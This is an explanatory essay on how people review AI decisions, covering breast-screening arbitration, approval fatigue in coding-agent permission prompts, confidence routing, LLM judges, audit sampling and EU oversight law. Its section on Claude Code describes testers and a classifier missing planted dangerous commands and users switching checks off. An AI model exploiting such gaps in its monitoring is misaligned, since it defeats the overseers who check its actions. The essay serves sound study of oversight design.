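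Who gets the saved time matters more. Some services let radiographers (the staff who take the images) do screening reads but not arbitrations. If the same arbitrators had the same hours for 60% more cases, their average time per case would fall from 132 seconds to 82. The time saved on screening reads would be about five times what the extra arbitrations need, so a service could avoid this drop by training more arbitrators or giving the existing ones fewer screening reads. But it may want to use the saved time elsewhere. The Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* (2026) that EDITH, a new English trial of AI in breast screening, will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists.

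Workload is also hard to predict. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations on old records risk underestimating the arbitration burden. The researchers in the NHS study had a similar problem when they tested their AI at two London services without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold using images about eight years old, and the services had since acquired newer mammography machines. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, aiming to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the all-human rate. At that limit, a fixed group of arbitrators would have 40% of their former time per case.

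### Quick dismissals in the GEMINI study

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram in the usual way, without seeing the AI's result. If the usual process cleared a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers looked again at the areas the AI had outlined. This happened for 1,345 women (12.4%). The senior readers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancers that the usual process had missed. A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

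| Length of review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine mammogram reading, which averages 59 seconds. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the senior readers were "willing and able to critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion". The readers' stated reasons for dismissing flags support this. In 54% of dismissals, they saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram, and in another 30% the marked area looked benign. An experienced reader may need only seconds to see either. Seven of the 11 cancers came from reviews that lasted under a minute, so the readers did not dismiss every flag they reviewed quickly.

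The reviews also took little time. Using the midpoint of each time band, they lasted about 12 hours in total, or roughly an hour for each cancer found. Two or three people were present, so the staff time was two to three times that. Larger panels do reduce the amount of reading saved by using AI, however. De Vries and colleagues simulated a workflow that kept these extra reviews but let the AI replace the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both cleared a woman. The number of human reads fell by 31% with one person doing each extra review, but by only 19% with three.

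A less favourable explanation is that the reviewers had got into the habit of dismissing flags quickly. They dismissed 96% of them, and after hundreds of false alarms they may have expected the next one to be false too. Ordinary arbitrations at the same centre take one to two minutes on average, so most of these reviews were quick by comparison. "No change since last time" could reflect a careful comparison or be a standard excuse. The longer reviews ended in more recalls, but this doesn't show that reviewers should have spent longer on the rest, because people look longer when they see something suspicious.

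Some radiologists describe a general distrust of AI alerts. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 users of a system that looks for bleeding in the skull. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and one-third of respondents said the time they spent on false alerts outweighed its benefits. Their distrust may be justified if most alerts are false, and a survey can't show how carefully they check each alert.

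Follow-up of the 1,290 women whose flags the GEMINI reviewers dismissed could decide between the two explanations. De Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers, but the three-year follow-up is not yet available. Radiologists could then re-examine the images of the women who later developed cancer. They should seldom see a tumour in the area the AI outlined if the reviewers judged each case critically, but should find visible tumours there if the reviewers dismissed flags out of habit, especially in the cases that took only a few seconds to review.

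*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison for human readers in Norway. Among 30,242 women whom a consensus meeting had cleared after at least one reader flagged them, 3.9 per 1,000 had an interval cancer within two years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women both readers had cleared. After adjustment for age and screening history, the women cleared at consensus had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screen. A higher cancer rate among the dismissed women in GEMINI would therefore not prove carelessness, since women cleared at ordinary consensus meetings also have a higher rate.

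GEMINI may also be too small for a reliable comparison of quick and slow dismissals. At the Norwegian rates, its 1,290 dismissed women would have only about 5 interval cancers and 12 cancers at the next screen. EDITH could provide enough cases if its organisers time the reviews and follow the women whom reviewers clear. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

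### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity can affect reviewers even when they have plenty of time. People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on 14 expert radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, where only about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer.

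The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. False alarms rose from 20% in ordinary work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. The settings differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that real patients should have motivated them more than an experiment would. But people may concentrate harder when they know that researchers will check every answer.

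Other experiments found similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they did not consistently become worse at telling targets from other items. The effect was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. The average effect is probably overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

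Reviewers are partly justified in wanting more evidence when the target is rare. Suppose a reviewer upholds 70% of flags on women with cancer and 10% of flags on healthy women. If 100 of 1,000 flagged women have cancer, the reviewer recalls 70 women with cancer and 90 healthy women. If only 10 have cancer, a reviewer applying the same standard recalls 7 women with cancer and 99 healthy women. A reviewer who wants to avoid recalling about 14 healthy women for each cancer has to be stricter, and will then miss more of the cancers.

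AI flags can make cancer much rarer in an arbitrator's queue. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, screening detected cancer in 7.5% of the women whom radiologists sent to the consensus meeting and in 1.2% of those whom only the AI sent. In GEMINI, reviewers found cancer in 0.8% of flagged women, while routine reading had found it in 1% of all the women screened. Cancer was therefore about as rare among the women the GEMINI reviewers checked as in ordinary screening, although the AI's outlines showed them where to look. If a service puts flags from the AI and from radiologists in one queue, the AI's false alarms might also make arbitrators stricter with their colleagues' flags.

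Feedback may strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. They suggest that such experiments may exaggerate the effect in real work, where feedback is slower. Feedback in screening is also one-sided, because follow-up at the clinic soon shows whether a recall was unnecessary, but a cancer that an arbitrator dismissed may not appear for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and difficult to mitigate, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

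### What a 97% approval rate can show

Coding agents, AI programs that write code and run commands on a user's computer, can require far more human decisions than a screening service does. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required users to approve each command or file change. The user has made no earlier judgment for the agent's to differ from, so this is not discrepancy-triggered review, but it shows what happens when people have to confirm many actions that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

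Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like an override rate, this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who catches every dangerous command and a user who catches none could differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

Planting known errors is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. If the testers did too, then by that stage they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a routine one. Some of the decline may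 reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

An automated classifier stopped 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the total stopped to just 943. Both missed the remaining 110. However, Anthropic used this study to support making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

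Users are less passive when the agent presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan covers many actions, and users may find it easier to judge than a single command. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because a user can reject a safe plan just to get a different one.

Heavy volume can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An approval rate calculated from the remaining prompts leaves out everything these users allowed in advance.

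### Fewer flags, more attention

A stricter threshold gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. De Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold for GEMINI. It would have flagged 896 women instead of 1,345, and reviewing those cases would have led to 45 recalls and detected 10 cancers. The extra 449 reviews under the looser threshold found one more cancer. But the simulations assume that workload does not affect how well people read, so they cannot show whether reviewers would have judged the 896 cases better with fewer to review.

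The number of cancers that review finds is the number of cancers flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that reviewers uphold. Suppose a loose threshold flags 40 cancers and reviewers uphold 30% of those flags, finding 12. With a strict threshold that flags only 30, reviewers would find more if having fewer false alarms to distract them led them to uphold over 40%. Whenever a stricter threshold keeps three quarters of the correct flags, the share upheld must rise by a third to break even.

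Reviewers may also take flags more seriously when they are rarer. In the German PRAIM study (Eisemann and colleagues), radiologists accepted about half of the infrequent alerts. But one in 11 PRAIM alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 122 flags in GEMINI, so the study cannot show whether radiologists accepted the alerts because they were rare or because they were more often right.

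The threshold for flagging cases sometimes depends on staffing. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes tests of an extra-review workflow like GEMINI's, after which the AI's threshold was tightened before live use to fit the site's capacity. The share of women flagged for extra review fell from 11.2% in the second pilot to 7.4%.

Managers can see the disadvantage of a loose threshold more easily than that of a strict one. False alarms fill the queue every day, while a cancer just below the threshold gets no extra review and may go undetected for years. ETS accepted a similar risk when it moved the TOEFL to confidence routing.

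A better machine can shorten the queue without this sacrifice. GEMINI's AI did not compare mammograms with earlier ones, and reviewers dismissed about 690 of its flags because they saw no notable change. A system that made the comparison itself might have halved the queue at the same threshold. It would need careful testing, however, because a cancer can look unchanged from one screen to the next. Warren and colleagues suspected that their arbitrators had dismissed some of the AI's correct flags for this reason.

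## What follows for AI systems that pass cases to humans

AI systems that check facts, grade answers or moderate posts often use confidence routing, which passes a case to a human only when the AI's confidence is low. Having a person judge every case first would eliminate most of the savings, but an organisation can still adopt two parts of discrepancy-triggered review. It can collect human judgments on a sample of the cases the AI settled, and it can withhold the AI's answer until reviewers have formed their own.

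### What confidence routing leaves unchecked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested confidence routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave it. If the confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of several online workers replaced the AI's verdict.

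The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences with low confidence, the workers were right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Routing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the 280 sentences it passed to reviewers. Nobody checked the other 125 or so, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was high. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

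A discrepancy rule would probably have exposed more of the AI's errors than routing did. If the workers' errors had been independent of the AI's, the workers would have disagreed with about 81% of its wrong verdicts, while routing reached 47%. But people would have had to rate all 1,918 sentences instead of 280, and a reviewer would have had to settle about 27% of them. Routing the uncertain cases and auditing a random sample of the others is a compromise that takes less human work.

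### What to show reviewers, and when

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways to help raters with the low-confidence sentences. The table compares individual raters who saw no AI output with two of the assisted groups.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
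| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped them most when the AI was right, but it also led them to repeat the AI's mistakes. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. This supports giving reviewers evidence they can check and withholding the AI's conclusion.

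In a later round, the raters had become much better at the task without help, and the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Raters shown everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now did worse than unassisted raters. An organisation would therefore have to retest its review screen as its reviewers gain experience.

The evidence in this experiment also came from the AI's own search, so raters may have missed whatever the search missed. Information the machine never had, such as a woman's earlier mammograms or an author's explanation of a post, is more valuable, but providing it takes time and may raise privacy problems. The argument for providing it is strong in principle, but most of the support comes from individual cases and reviewers' stated reasons rather than from experiments.

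Recording a human judgment before showing the machine's adds little work if the reviewer has to study the item anyway. The evidence that it improves the final decision is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI, but this step barely protected the radiologists in Pesapane's small experiment. The first judgment is still worth keeping because the organisation can compare it with the AI's answer later.

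The evidence is weakest on whether to tell reviewers that an opinion came from a machine. The Greek teachers left larger errors in harsh marks when they believed the marks came from an AI, while second readers in Strasbourg corrected more errors when they knew the source. A reasonable compromise is to hide the source until the reviewer has made a first judgment, then disclose it so that a reviewer who knows the machine's typical mistakes can look for them. An organisation could also disclose the source in a random half of cases and see which half its reviewers judge better.

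### How many agreed cases to audit

Both routing and discrepancy rules need a blind audit of a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed. The sample size depends on how rare the errors are.

Suppose 1% of agreed cases are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen agreed cases are all correct is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 cases, so reviewing 299 gives a 95% chance of including at least one error. Auditors may not recognise every error, so the last column assumes they notice half.

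| Share of agreed cases that are wrong | Cases to review if auditors notice every error | Cases to review if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If an audit of 299 cases finds no errors, the organisation can be fairly confident that the rate of errors its auditors would notice is below 1%, but it can't conclude that there are none. If the rate were 0.5%, an audit of this size would still find nothing 22% of the time, and 100,000 agreed cases would contain 500 errors. The audit also can't detect mistakes that the auditors would make too, such as those caused by a bias they share with the machine and the first reader.

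Even if an audit finds no errors, the machine may still misjudge some groups of people. If 5% of candidates write in a style that the machine misjudges, a random sample of 299 essays will include only about 15 of theirs. An organisation that wants the same assurance for these candidates needs another sample of 299 essays, all from that group.

At five minutes a case, 299 reviews take about 25 hours, a modest amount of time for a large programme. Reviewers would find an error sooner in a poor system. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences it was confident about, so a random sample of 38 of those sentences would have had a 95% chance of including an error.

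### Planted cases and both overturning rates

An audit estimates how many errors escape review, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers handle the cases they receive. Mixing in cases with known answers can measure this, as Anthropic did by planting dangerous commands among its permission prompts.

To measure both overturning rates, an organisation must plant some disputes in which the machine was right and some in which it was wrong. If it planted only the machine's errors, a reviewer who overturned every machine score would get a perfect result. With 100 planted cases of each kind, it could estimate each rate to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to judge a team, but each reviewer would see too few of the cases to be compared fairly with the others.

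Planted errors take up reviewing time, and the organisation must make sure that a ruling on one has no real effect, such as a letter recalling a patient. It also needs to keep them rare, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a queue full of planted errors could make reviewers look more alert than they usually are.

There is good evidence that planted cases can measure reviewers' performance, but much less reason to expect them to improve it, because the low-prevalence effect has been so hard to reduce.

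### Three evaluation designs from 2026

Researchers who use language models to grade other AI systems also need people to check the grades. Three recent designs differ in how they control what those people see.

*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing applications such as an HR chatbot. Reviewers see a language model's suggested label and the claims the model highlighted. To reduce automation bias, they must choose a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This makes it slightly harder to click through without thinking, but a reviewer can still pick the suggested label without checking it.

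The reviewers' labels then determine which of three model judges may score answers automatically. A judge qualifies by default if its macro F1, an average of how well it identifies each label, is above 0.5. On a yes-or-no question, random guesses that match the proportions of yes and no labels would score about 0.5, so even a small bias in the human labels could allow a poor judge to qualify. Suppose a judge would agree with independent reviewers on 60% of cases. If it also supplies the suggestions, and reviewers adopt a quarter of those they would otherwise have rejected, measured agreement rises to 70% even though the judge is no better.

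In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) evaluated a system that writes social media posts. Two people scored each post, and a third made the final decision if their scores differed by at least two points or they disagreed about whether the post broke a rule. The third reviewer saw neither the earlier human scores nor the language model's, and so could not anchor on either. But the first two reviewers agreed no better than chance on two of the main measures, and 201 of the 240 posts went to the third, so the final scores mostly reflect one person's opinion. Blind review can't make up for unclear scoring criteria, and Zhao and colleagues plan to clarify theirs and train reviewers to apply them consistently.

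Their language model was much more consistent, since its repeated scores usually differed by no more than a point. But its scores and the adjudicated human scores pointed in the same direction on only one of the study's four comparisons, so a consistent machine score can still measure the wrong thing.

Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, studied how a chat assistant retrieves old messages. An AI graded the assistant's answers, and two people independently regraded 125 of them. They then settled their 22 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the AI's grades. The 125 included a random sample of 100 from all the graded answers, so the check could also find AI mistakes that no disagreement had exposed. The people's final grades matched the AI's on 92 of the 99 randomly sampled answers that could be clearly compared.

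The researchers had chosen the other 25 answers for closer inspection, and there the AI scorer agreed with the human reviewers on only 14 out of 21. If the researchers had checked only these answers, the AI scorer would have looked much less accurate than it was. In one group of disputed answers, the assistant had found nothing relevant but gave general advice that happened to contain the right answer. The AI scorer accepted these answers under the scoring guide and the human reviewers rejected them, so the dispute was partly about what the guide should reward.

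None of the three designs, as used, can detect anchoring on the machine's score. The second and third prevent it by hiding the score. Anchoring can occur in Kaleidoscope, but every reviewer sees the machine's suggestion, so there are no labels made without it for comparison. Knight and colleagues could, however, detect one grader's influence on the other, because they kept the grades from before the discussion.

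Kaleidoscope could test whether the suggested label influences reviewers by hiding it in a random half of cases. If reviewers agreed with the model more often when they saw its label, the difference would measure that influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 80%, the test would need about 290 cases in each half. The pilot had about 40 human-reviewed answers in total. Some of the cases would also need known answers, to check whether the suggestions make reviewers more accurate or less.

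### How language-model judges decide when to escalate

A model that grades other models' answers needs a confidence threshold below which it won't decide alone. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, replaced guesswork about this threshold with a statistical test. Their judges compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. The procedure works as follows:

1. The organisation chooses the highest rate of disagreement with people that it will accept, such as 10%, and the risk it will take that the test misleads it, also 10% in their experiments.
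2. People give their preferences on a few hundred calibration cases. The judge gives an answer and a confidence for the same cases.
3. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the organisation counts how often the judge disagrees with people in the cases above it. From this count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate, which allows for luck in the sample.
4. It lowers the threshold in steps and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds 10%.
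5. On new cases, the judge's answer stands if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise a stronger model tries, with a threshold of its own. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no answer.

The test is strict because it allows for luck. If 200 calibration cases are above the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them (7%) and still pass, even though the limit is 10%.

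The threshold is useful only if the confidence figures are informative, and Jung and colleagues found that the models were overconfident. They obtained better figures by prompting the model several times, with example preferences from a different simulated person each time, and averaging the results. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, the models settled 56% of cases. The procedure does not involve people at the last step, so an organisation that wanted answers to the other 44% would have to provide reviewers.

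The guarantee covers the average rate of agreement on the cases the judges accept, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. It held in about 91% of 1,000 trials, as designed, and also in a test where the new answers came from different models than the calibration answers. But the judges can meet the guaranteed average and still do badly on a group of cases, and the guarantee does not cover the escalated cases.

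Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a looser test that accepts more cases. For 200 accepted calibration cases and a 10% error limit, it would allow 19 disagreements instead of 14. But it guarantees only that the error rate stays within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets. An organisation usually calibrates once, so its own error rate could exceed the limit. Badshah and colleagues also ask the judge about each pair of answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. If the two results conflict, the judge's confidence falls.

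*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes another approach, in which the system first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It then selects one answer if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. A shortlist could save a reviewer time, but because it is itself a machine judgment, it could also anchor the reviewer's judgment.

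All three methods count a judgment as correct if it matches human preferences. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that the first two address subjective preferences rather than factual correctness. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the people are right on 80%. The judge could be right on anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether it disagrees with people when they are right or when they are wrong. If people prefer confident answers to accurate ones, a judge with the same preference will pass the test easily.

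People also disagree more about the cases that are escalated. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of people shared the majority preference on the cases the judges accepted, compared with 82% on the cases they declined. A single reviewer is therefore less likely to agree with the majority on the escalated cases, which is a reason to use several.

Escalating to a stronger model corrects few confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 errors that a judge called Jev had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three stronger language models repeated 82 of them, so sending all 83 cases to those models would have corrected only one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger model, but it reports a type of writing on which every language-model judge tested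 was confident but performed close to chance. A human audit of accepted cases is the natural safeguard, if people can judge those cases better than the models can.

### Setting thresholds by cost and capacity

The threshold for passing cases to people also determines how much work they get. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that minimised the combined cost of reviews and missed errors in content moderation. They trained a second model to predict whether a moderation decision was right, using signals such as the probabilities the first model gave to each possible answer. For GPT-4o mini's decisions on text, using this second model instead of the best standard confidence measure reduced the cases sent to people from 331 to 148 out of about 900, and the estimated cost from $132 to $38. The savings were smaller and less consistent for videos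 in 12 languages.

Their calculation assumes that a reviewer catches every error and introduces none. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, and let *a* and *b* again be the overturning rates for its wrong and right calls. Reviewing a case is worthwhile when

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* > cost of a review / cost of a mistake.

If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, perfect reviewers should see every case in which the AI has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Reviewers who reverse 75% of the AI's wrong calls and 10% of its right ones should see only cases in which that chance is above about 13%. Below that, the errors they introduce cancel out most or all of the benefit of the errors they correct. An organisation that doesn't know how often its reviewers reverse right and wrong calls could send them many cases that they will make worse.

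Reviewers' time also limits how many cases a system can pass to them. If they have 100 hours a month and need five minutes per case, they can review 1,200. After setting aside 300 for an audit and 200 for planted cases, the organisation has room for 700 uncertain cases and can set the threshold to send about that many. The drawback is that some cases just above the threshold will be wrong. Evidence that reviewers judge better when they have fewer cases is still indirect, but more review does not always improve results. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, raising the threshold from 62% to 75% would have sent people more than twice as many sentences, and the combined result would have been no more accurate than the AI alone.

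Why an AI is uncertain can matter as much as how uncertain it is. Bachar and colleagues have the model indicate whether it lacks evidence or the policy is unclear. They propose sending cases that lack evidence to a senior reviewer and using cases where the policy is unclear to improve the policy. Sending an unclear-policy case to another reviewer wouldn't settle what the policy means for everyone else who applies it.

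### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract makes such a decision necessary, when legislation authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

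In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks made the lending decisions, but the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person sign off on a machine's score. The same reasoning might apply to an automated test score that largely determines whether a university admits someone, though the Court ruled only on credit scores.

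A discrepancy rule fits Article 22 fairly well, because a person judges every case. It would fit poorly if that person saw the machine's answer first and usually copied it. Under confidence routing, nobody judges the cases that the machine scores with high confidence. If the decision has a significant effect, those cases fall under Article 22 even if people carefully review all the others. Auditing a random sample doesn't change this for people whose cases aren't sampled, so the organisation needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. A right to human intervention, like the complaint procedure in the Digital Services Act, helps only those who use it.

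According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to judge every case, so confidence routing could comply. But the article also expects overseers to be able to detect unexpected behaviour, and they would struggle to do this in high-confidence cases if they saw only low-confidence ones. A random audit of the high-confidence cases would help them detect it.

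Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard, because the Greek teachers were sceptical of AI grading and still showed the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the machine's errors reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Only an experiment could show whether reviewers override the machine when they should, since a checklist could confirm only that they have an override button.

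The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The accompanying recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system.

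Neither of the two review designs would on its own satisfy this rule. Under a discrepancy rule, if the first person agreed with the machine, no second person would check the match. Under confidence routing, a confident match might not be reviewed by anyone. In the two-person check, unlike in arbitration, one objection is enough to block action and no third person breaks the tie. The check protects people from false matches but can't recover a match the system missed.

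The word "separately" suggests that the two people should not simply consult each other, but both may still know that the machine has proposed a match. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 4%. If seeing the machine's match gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 12%, by the formula for agreed errors. Mixing in pairs of images that the machine had not matched would make it harder for the checkers to rely on its answer.

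Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, employment and credit assessment. The annotated text at *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

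### When reviewers cannot judge the work unaided

All of these designs assume that a person can form a useful opinion of the item, which will be true less often as AI systems take on harder work. The table shows how a discrepancy rule for yes-or-no questions performs if the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the human's errors are independent of the machine's.

| Human reader's accuracy | Disputed cases | Share of disputes in which the machine is wrong |
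|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

A disagreement between the machine and a human reader is a useful warning when the reader is right 90% of the time. If the reader is guessing, half of all cases go to review, and the machine is wrong in 10% of them, the same share as overall, so the organisation would learn as much by choosing cases with a coin flip. Blind review keeps the reader's opinion independent, but a guess still provides no information about whether the machine is wrong.

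Adding readers helps only if each of them is right more often than chance. A majority vote of five independent readers who are each right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time, but a vote of five who are guessing would still be right only 50% of the time. Training can help more. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the average accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in the last.

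Help from another AI has had mixed results. Jain and colleagues gave some raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, and these raters did no better than those without help. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which debate helped only when the debaters knew things that the judge did not. People did better with CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work, than they did alone, but no better than the AI alone.

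Giving people evidence they can check is more promising, because it breaks a question they can't answer into smaller ones they can. A rater who has never heard of a historical event can still see whether a quotation supports a claim about it. But this works only if the claim can be divided and the evidence is complete, because a reviewer who confirms every step the AI presents may still miss one it left out.

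If this also fails, an organisation can check decisions against outcomes instead of reviewers' opinions. Later cancer diagnoses, for example, can reveal errors that every radiologist would have accepted, though too late to help the women concerned. Until outcomes are known, the organisation could limit how much the system decides alone.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary for questions about human values, because human preferences are by definition what people prefer. This is persuasive for questions such as how polite a reply should be, but less so when the preference depends on facts that the reviewer can't judge. For example, a patient can say whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment, but needs an accurate prognosis to know whether the treatment would extend their life.
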